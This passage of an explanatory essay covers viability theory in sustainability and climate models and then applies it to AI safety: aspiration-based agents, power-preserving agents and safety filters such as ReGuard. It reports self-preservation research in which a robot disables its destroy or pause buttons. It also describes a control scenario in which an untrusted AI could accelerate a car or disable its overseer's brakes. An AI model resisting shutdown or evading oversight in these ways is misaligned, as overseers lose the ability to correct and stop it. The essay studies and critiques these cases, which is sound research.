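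Two of the paper's examples show the worse regions. In one, a dirty and a clean technology compete, and each becomes cheaper the more of it producers have made. The limit is a maximum use of the dirty technology. If the clean technology is far enough ahead, it wins unaided, and the system is in a shelter. If it is somewhat behind, the system is in a glade, because a temporary subsidy can bring it to the shelter without exceeding the limit. If the clean technology is too far behind, even the subsidy cannot stop the dirty one from taking over, and the system is in an abyss or already in a trench. The other example is a model of population and forest on Easter Island. For some parameter values, the whole state space is an eddy. By switching between a low and a high harvest rate, the islanders can repeatedly bring the population back within the limits, but they cannot keep it there.

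### The lake dilemma

In a "lake" region, the manager must choose between always staying within the limits and eventually reaching a state that is safe without management. Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with two plant species that compete for a patch of land and change the soil in their own favour. Harvesting removes some of both, and the plants must cover more than 65 percent of the patch to stay within the limit.

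If the less productive species dominates, normal harvesting leaves its cover at about 52 percent, below the 65 percent limit. Halving the harvest rate raises its cover to about 79 percent, but only for as long as the restriction lasts. The more productive species can maintain 79 percent under normal harvesting, so a patch it dominates is in a shelter. If the manager protects this species, it can spread from a small remnant and take over, but during the transition the soil suits neither species well and total cover falls below the limit. The manager can therefore either restrict the harvest forever or accept a temporary breach of the limit.

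The theory does not settle the choice. A precautionary rule of avoiding the worst favours the shelter, because management can fail, while a preference for stability favours staying in the lake. Heitzig and colleagues suggest making this decision before any optimization, and they expect similar dilemmas in climate policy. For example, a rapid move to a carbon-free economy might temporarily reduce welfare in poorer countries. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might avoid that harm, but interrupting it would cause very rapid warming.

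In a *time-unlimited lake*, management can keep the system in the lake indefinitely, so the manager can postpone the decision. In a *time-limited lake*, the system must eventually leave, so the decision has a deadline. The system can still stay within the limits forever, but only by entering a backwater, from which it can never reach the shelter.

Heitzig and colleagues apply the same distinctions to planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on climate change, biodiversity loss and other pressures on the Earth. A threshold on carbon alone ignores where the system is heading, so they propose stricter boundaries inside it. One is the edge of the viability kernel, beyond which a breach is unavoidable. Another encloses only the shelters and glades, and the strictest encloses only the shelters. The acceptable level of one variable then depends on the others, just as the distance a car needs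 to stop depends on its speed. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), an early draft of *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, cites a viability study which found that humanity's capacity to respect the climate boundary is shrinking rapidly.

### A climate model with three variables

To compute the regions for a larger example, Kittel and colleagues built a model with three state variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC). Y is the world's yearly economic output in US dollars. S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy, which the model measures by past renewable production in gigajoules (GJ). They change according to

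A′ = E − A/50

Y′ = (β − θA)·Y

S′ = R − S/50

with time in years. E is carbon emissions, and nature absorbs a fiftieth of the excess carbon each year. Output grows at a basic rate β of 3 percent a year, minus climate damage in proportion to A, with θ = 8.57·10⁻⁵. The damage cancels the growth at A = 350. Renewable production R adds to knowledge, and a fiftieth of the knowledge fades each year.

Energy use is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply a share 1/(1 + (S/σ)²) of it, where S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. When S equals the break-even level σ = 4·10¹² GJ, fossil and renewable energy cost the same and each supplies half. More knowledge makes renewables cheaper, so their use grows, which adds more knowledge.

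Excess carbon must be at most 345 GtC, and output must be at least 4·10¹³ US$ a year, roughly the world's output in 2000. (The paper prints the carbon condition as A > 345, with the inequality sign reversed.) The manager has two options besides the default. *Low growth* halves β to 1.5 percent. *Energy transition*, through carbon taxes or renewable subsidies, lowers σ to 2.83·10¹² GJ, which halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels.

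By default, the model ends in one of two ways. In the green outcome, output and knowledge grow without bound and excess carbon falls towards zero. In the fossil outcome, renewables disappear and the economy stagnates at A = 350 and Y = 4.84·10¹³, with carbon just above its limit. Low growth moves this resting point to A = 175 and Y = 2.42·10¹³, where output is too low.

Kittel and colleagues mistakenly write that no growth rate puts the fossil resting point within both limits. The rate of 2.7 percent that they use later does so, giving A = 315 and Y = 4.35·10¹³ by their formulas, and any rate between about 2.5 and 2.95 percent also works. The manager can produce such a rate by switching rapidly between 3 and 1.5 percent. This creates a backwater, a fossil economy without growth that stays within the limits only under permanent management.

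The estimated current state, based on data from around 2015, is A = 240 GtC, Y = 7·10¹³ US$ and S = 5·10¹¹ GJ. This state satisfies both limits but is precarious. Emissions are about 10 GtC a year and natural uptake is 4.8, so the remaining 105 GtC would last a little over 20 years at these rates. At this output, knowledge grows by default only if S exceeds about 6.9·10¹¹ GJ, so it is currently shrinking. Energy transition lowers that threshold to about 3.4·10¹¹ GJ, which lets knowledge grow, but by less than 1 percent a year at first.

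Kittel and colleagues computed the regions with Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm, after rescaling each variable from a range of zero to infinity to a range of 0 to 1. They place the current state in a time-limited lake. The manager can reach the green shelter through energy transition, breaking a limit on the way, or enter the backwater through low growth and depend on management forever. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), a related method for models of living organisms, searches directly for the surfaces that separate regions with different survival outcomes, so it does not have to sample points throughout the state space as the grid algorithm does.

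### Lake or glade?

Strnad and colleagues got a different result with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. On the same climate model with the same limits, their program found paths from the current state to the green shelter that break neither limit. That would put the current state in a glade. The practical difference is large, because a manager in a glade can avoid both a temporary breach and permanent management by acting promptly.

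On the successful paths, the trained program used low growth and energy transition together at first, then mainly energy transition. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded distance from the limits, the program always headed for the shelter. When they rewarded only staying within the limits, some paths ended in the backwater, which is just as good by that measure.

In the final version of their paper, Kittel and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and note that their classification depends on the grid's resolution. The glade in their results is only a thin layer next to the shelter. If the grid computation approximates capture basins from the inside, as they believe, a coarse grid can miss part of such a layer and label it a lake. One path that respects both limits is enough to show that a state is in a glade, but a grid computation may fail to find such a path just because the grid is too coarse.

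But the two studies also gave the manager different options. Kittel and colleagues list low growth and energy transition as separate controls, so the manager can alternate between them but cannot apply both fully at once. Their 2017 draft confirms that they mean this kind of mixture when they refer to combined use. Strnad and colleagues let the manager apply both at full strength at once.

A rough integration of the model's equations suggests that this difference alone can explain the disagreement. With both options on for 35 years, output falls to about 4.9·10¹³ US$ and carbon levels off near 324 GtC, while knowledge rises to about 6.7·10¹¹ GJ. Energy transition alone then brings the system to the shelter about a century after the start, within both limits. If the options have to alternate in a fixed ratio, low growth must be on about four-fifths of the time to keep carbon below 345 GtC.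 Knowledge then falls to about 4·10¹¹ GJ within 40 years. At the reduced output, energy transition can no longer make knowledge grow, and raising output enough for it to grow again would break the carbon limit. This does not prove that the state is in a lake under the original options, because a ratio that varies over time might do better.

The calculation uses the energy-transition option from Kittel and colleagues. Strnad and colleagues give a much stronger option in their appendix, with σ lowered to 10¹² GJ, which would make the green path even easier. This may be a misprint, since *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same setup and gives the weaker value.

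Wolf and colleagues trained four learning algorithms on the model with a looser carbon limit of 600 GtC. Programs that reached the green outcome usually applied both options during the first 23 steps. From some starting states, every attempt seemed bound to fail. The researchers suspected that even an optimal policy could not succeed from those states, but they could not establish this. Computing the capture basin would answer the question, up to the error of the grid.

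Learning has the advantage over a grid when there are more variables. Strnad and colleagues also used it to find paths within the limits in a model with seven variables, where a grid is hardly practical. Early in training, the program often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which seemed harmless until carbon crossed its limit after year 100. It learned to act earlier only after many more attempts, and its success rate later declined again, possibly because it had lost its record of those early years. Random errors in the observed state could also sharply reduce its success rate.

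### Uncertain inputs and a single manager

Even a perfect computation would be of little use for understanding the real climate, because the model has no carbon cycle and warming in the model follows carbon without delay. The current value of the most important variable, renewable knowledge S, is also uncertain. Kittel and colleagues started from about 2·10¹² GJ of past renewable production, subtracted half for lost knowledge, and halved the result again to be cautious. Without the second halving, S would be 10¹² GJ, and renewable knowledge would already be growing even with no policy.

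The thresholds are also open to dispute. The limit of 345 GtC corresponds to 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, the upper end of the uncertainty range around a proposed boundary of 350 ppm. The current state is estimated at 400 ppm, so the stricter boundary would put it outside K, and therefore in neither a lake nor a glade. Heitzig and colleagues used the stricter boundaries in 2016 and placed the Earth outside the acceptable region. Kittel and colleagues point out that the output limit ignores how income is distributed.

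What counts as the default is also debatable. If a carbon tax becomes a lasting rule that no government has to defend, it arguably belongs to the default dynamics, and some states that were in a glade or backwater become part of a shelter.

Finally, these models assume a single manager who can switch policies for the whole world at once. Real governments, companies and voters have different interests and may disagree about how the system works. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021) address disagreement about how the system works in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*. They observe that the applications in Oubraham and Zaccour's review all assume one agreed model.

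Alvarez and colleagues use the example of a lake, in the ordinary sense, polluted by phosphorus from farm fertilizer. Farmers and local officials agree on a maximum phosphorus concentration and on the minimum phosphorus input that farming needs. They disagree about how quickly the lake loses phosphorus and how much its sediment releases again. Alvarez and colleagues treat each party's model as a disturbance of a central one and look for the *guaranteed viability kernel*, the states from which suitable controls keep the lake within the limits whichever model is right. This protects the group against being wrong about the lake, but it requires everyone to accept the same limits and possible controls. It also doesn't stop a farmer who accepts both from leaving the cuts in fertilizer to the neighbours.

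## AI safety: constraints in place of maximization

Heitzig's later work, on AI agents that make decisions on people's behalf, starts from the same reluctance to combine everything of value in one function and maximize it. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries to write down such a function and still disagree, so Heitzig expects any formula given to an AI to leave something out. A powerful agent that maximizes the formula will sacrifice whatever is missing from it, even for a tiny gain in the score. He concludes that no powerful AI should maximize any objective. He considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a powerful agent can also do harm without maximizing anything.

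SatisfIA, a research project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute, designs agents whose goals are *aspirations*, constraints that the agent has to meet. In the project's example, an AI that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global economic output, rather than maximize some function of temperature and output. The limits in the climate model of Kittel and colleagues have the same form.

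### How an aspiration-based agent decides

In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value. "Expected" means averaged over chance, including the agent's own random choices. The project's example is a household robot that shops for apples and can buy one or two packs of three at the market. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but public transport does so only with probability 2/3.

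The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still attain after each action:

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the aspiration is 5 apples. For each action, the robot takes the value in the action's range that is closest to 5, which gives 5 for walking, 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one action whose value is at most 5 and one whose value is at least 5, and randomizes between them so that the average is exactly 5. Only walking reaches 5, so the robot walks. At the market the aspiration is still 5. One pack gives 3 apples and two packs give 6, so the robot buys one pack with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3.

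With an aspiration of 2.5, the robot has more choice. It can walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. Or it can take public transport, whose range of 2 to 4 contains 2.5, but then it has to update its aspiration when it sees the outcome. The value 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. If it arrives too late, its new aspiration is 0. The average new aspiration is 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

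As in viability theory, the system stays within a feasible set. From any state paired with an aspiration that is feasible there, the agent has a choice that leads to another such pair, whatever the random outcome. The set of these pairs therefore has the defining property of a viability domain. The behaviour at the edge is also similar. A robot with an aspiration of 6 has to walk and buy two packs, just as a car at the edge of its kernel has to brake fully. An aspiration at the top of the feasible range thus turns the agent back into a maximizer. Heitzig and his co-authors do not present the method as an application of viability theory, however, so the connection lies in structure and authorship.

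The guarantee is also weaker than viability because it concerns only the average. The robot that aims for 5 apples brings back either 3 or 6, never 5. In an example from Heitzig's team, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature could get the right average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm is meant to favour intermediate actions, but a correct average does not rule out extreme ones.

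*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities, which makes stricter goals possible. One of the quantities can be the probability of an undesired event, with an upper limit β. If the event is that the system breaks a limit before the end, the aspiration is feasible in exactly those states from which some policy keeps the probability of a breach at or below β. These states form the probabilistic, finite-horizon viability kernel that Eisele and colleagues approximate with their learned filter.

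With several quantities, the attainable totals form a region with many corners instead of a range. Dima and colleagues approximate this region from inside. For two quantities they use a triangle whose corners are the expected totals of three reference policies, and for d quantities they use the corresponding shape with d + 1 corners. The agent can attain any point inside the shape by mixing the reference policies, so it never relies on a total that is out of reach. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. This is efficient for a given list of states, but the list can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables (the curse of dimensionality). The proof also assumes that the agent knows all transition probabilities and never returns to a state.

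Many policies usually meet an aspiration, so the agent can choose a safe one. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, for example one learned from people doing similar tasks. They also suggest avoiding states with a high *disordering potential*, in which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a deterministic world where each action leads to a different state, this potential is the logarithm of the number of sequences of events the agent could bring about. These criteria only influence the choice among actions, because fully optimizing any of them would bring back the problem of maximization.

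### Objections to non-maximizing agents

Readers of Heitzig's research agenda objected that the idea of an agent that maximizes nothing is incoherent, because a utility function can describe any consistent behaviour. Heitzig agrees that such a function always exists, since one can assign 1 to a program's actual output and 0 to every other, and the program then "maximizes" that function. But this function is constructed from the behaviour and did not produce it. He considers an agent or a training process dangerous when it searches for the maximum of a function given in advance. This answer seems right, since the constructed function can't be used to predict what the agent will do next.

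A related worry is that an agent with a limited goal may still maximize its probability of reaching that goal. An agent told to make a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to be more certain of reaching a billion. Heitzig proposes specifying a probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent has no reason to keep raising it. This works only if the aspiration has an upper limit, because an agent that must succeed with a probability of *at least* 90 percent meets its goal just as well at 99.99 percent.

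Other critics argue that the real problem is mismatched goals. A competent agent that wants something different from what people want is dangerous whether or not it maximizes, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Heitzig replies that people's goals conflict with each other, so no AI can match them all, and that he has not seen a formal argument that non-maximizing agents would seek power just as often. The objection still has force, because a robot can meet its aspiration of 5 apples by stealing them. Giving up maximization allows an agent to choose a harmless policy, but it still needs the additional safety criteria to pick one out.

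### An agent that increases human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do give an AI an objective, namely the power of the people around it. The AI does not try to find out what a person wants. It considers many goals the person might have and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach each goal g, allowing for human error and for the behaviour of others. The person's power, measured in bits, is

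W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can choose among four goals and is certain to reach the chosen one has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 · ¼ = 1 and the power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities thus rewards reliability.

To account for several people's power, the AI adds up 2^(−W) over all of them and tries to keep the sum low. Two people with 1 bit each give ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses that bit, that person's term rises to 1, and no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 1. The AI also counts future power, which discourages it from giving people a lot of power now if that would leave them with less later.

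Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and the rest of the grid. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any reward for the person's actual goal, but the result covers only one tiny environment with a single simulated person.

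This agent is hard to reconcile with Heitzig's earlier position. The SatisfIA project distinguished its approach from "soft optimization", which still uses an objective function but pursues it less strictly. The power-based agent is a soft optimizer, since it selects better actions more often without always selecting the best. In the experiment, halving an action's long-term cost made the robot 32 times as likely to choose it. The softness is again there because the measure probably misses something important about power. But this agent still treats more of the measured quantity as better, whereas an aspiration-based agent doesn't need more once its aspiration is met.

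The difference matters when people want to switch the agent off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if it expects people to press either button too often or if its help adds too much to their power. Both papers concede that such an agent may sometimes refuse to be paused, but leave open whether this is undesirable, since the agent refuses only when doing so increases human power by its own measure. If that measure is wrong, however, the agent may refuse to be paused when people most need to pause it.

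In the terms of Heitzig's sustainability work, a robot that makes itself indispensable moves people from a shelter, where they are safe without management, into a region where they depend on it. The 2026 paper proposes a partial remedy. The robot's designers could make it assume that it will, with some small probability, start acting at random or reducing human power. This would give it a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

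In the same paper, Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could instead pursue some other goal under the constraint that long-term human power never falls below its initial level. This is a viability constraint, and they note that it may be infeasible. It can be met only if the initial state lies in the viability kernel of the set of states with at least that much power. Because the limit is the initial level itself, the initial state lies on the edge of that set, and a single unavoidable loss would break the constraint. A somewhat lower limit would leave room for some losses. The constraint set also changes with the AI's policy, because how much power people have depends partly on what the AI will do later, whereas in viability theory the set is given in advance.

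### Safe sets for language models

Two proposals from control engineering explicitly apply safe sets to AI. One, *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), distinguishes people's values, which an AI may trade off against each other, from their needs, which it must always respect. In one example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. If it tells the child to take a bowl, nothing bad happens yet, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

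The state in this proposal is the AI's internal representation of the conversation and the world. The *failure set* contains the internal states in which the AI judges that it may have violated a need. Bajcsy and Fisac define the safe set as the states from which some AI policy avoids failure forever, for every human behaviour considered possible. This set is a discriminating kernel, with the human as the disturbance. They prove that a safety filter keeps the system out of the failure set whatever the underlying AI proposes, as long as the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback policy will succeed and people behave within the assumed bounds.

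The bounds on users' reactions are difficult to choose. If they allow every reaction, many harmless questions may have no safe answer, since someone could misuse almost any answer. If they are too narrow, the guarantee fails when a user reacts in a way they exclude. Because the filter's components would have to be learned, Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

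Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built such a filter, called ReGuard. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. Blocking is safe only if the system stays safe when the AI does nothing. If an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output still leads to a crash. ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the eventual outcomes of actions, so that it both predicts failure and proposes actions to avoid it.

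In the first task, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to get past two obstacles to the far end of a road. The models received only a text description of the scene and could steer left, steer right or go straight. When each system chose all the actions itself, the results were:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that sees the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
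| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other language models, including larger ones, which raised their success rates without retraining them. For comparison, they trained a version of the guardrail LlamaGuard to detect whether the next step would cause a collision. This monitor did not improve success much, even when paired with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs on its own, because it flagged a collision only one step ahead, when it was often too late to recover. This is good evidence for the central idea of viability theory, since the monitor checked only whether a limit was about to be broken and missed the earlier states from which breaking it was already unavoidable.

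In the second task, an AI had to bring a shopping cart's total below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while three small Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few to tell close results apart. Strictly speaking, this task involves a capture basin, since the cart starts above the budget and has to reach the permitted region in time. The driving task also has a target, so the set ReGuard learns there is closer to a capture basin than to a viability kernel.

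In the third task, the AI played a passenger advising a driver simulated by another language model. Without advice, the driver reached the goal in 44.9 percent of runs. With ReGuard stepping in when it predicted danger, the figure rose to 64.2 percent. ReGuard was less persuasive with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. When it gave advice at every step, that driver succeeded in 53.3 percent of runs, compared with 42.9 percent when the advice came from the same model before safety training. The task was easier because ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre and only had to find convincing words.

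### What does not carry over easily

Most harms, unlike a shopping budget, are hard to write down as constraints. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the failure set: rules set by society and built in by designers, common sense extracted from language models, direct feedback from users, and needs that the AI infers from a person's behaviour. Each can miss something. An AI may not detect that a remark has hurt someone, and a user may forget to mention an allergy. Heitzig's argument against objective functions therefore applies to constraints as well, because limits protect only what someone has thought to include. For example, SatisfIA's climate goal sets limits on temperature and economic output, but it would permit a policy that meets both by letting poor countries go hungry.

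Even a well-chosen failure set is useful only if the AI can detect when it is approaching failure. A car's speed and its distance from an obstacle determine whether it can stop in time, but a language model's internal state may be identical in two situations that differ in a crucial fact, such as whether the child's bowl is metal. A filter that relies on this state alone can't distinguish the safe situation from the dangerous one. It can treat both as dangerous, or the AI can ask about the bowl. The theorem of Bajcsy and Fisac guarantees only that the AI never enters a state it recognizes as failure, so someone could still get hurt in a state it doesn't recognize.

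Even in a simple simulation, ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car. Pandya and colleagues say this is because it overestimates its ability to recover. Such errors make the computed safe set too large, which is more dangerous than making it too small. They offer no formal guarantee, and the training requires a simulator that reliably detects harm, which does not exist for many of the tasks people give to AI agents.

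The last difficulty is that the viability kernel requires only that a safe choice of controls exists. The theory assumes that whoever holds the controls wants to make that choice. This assumption fails for a badly trained or deceptive AI. Its actions must then be treated as disturbances, and the relevant safe set contains the states from which the overseers can keep the system within limits whatever the AI does.

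This set can be much smaller. Suppose an untrusted AI drives the car from the first section, and a human overseer can take over the brakes one second after the AI starts to misbehave. If the car is moving at 10 m/s, the AI can accelerate for that second, covering 12.5 metres and reaching 15 m/s. The overseer then needs another 22.5 metres to stop, so the safe distance rises from 10 metres to 35. If the AI can also disable the overseer's brakes, no distance is safe. Bajcsy and Fisac are accordingly optimistic only if unauthorized parties cannot remove or alter the safety mechanism. For a capable AI agent, those parties have to include the agent itself.
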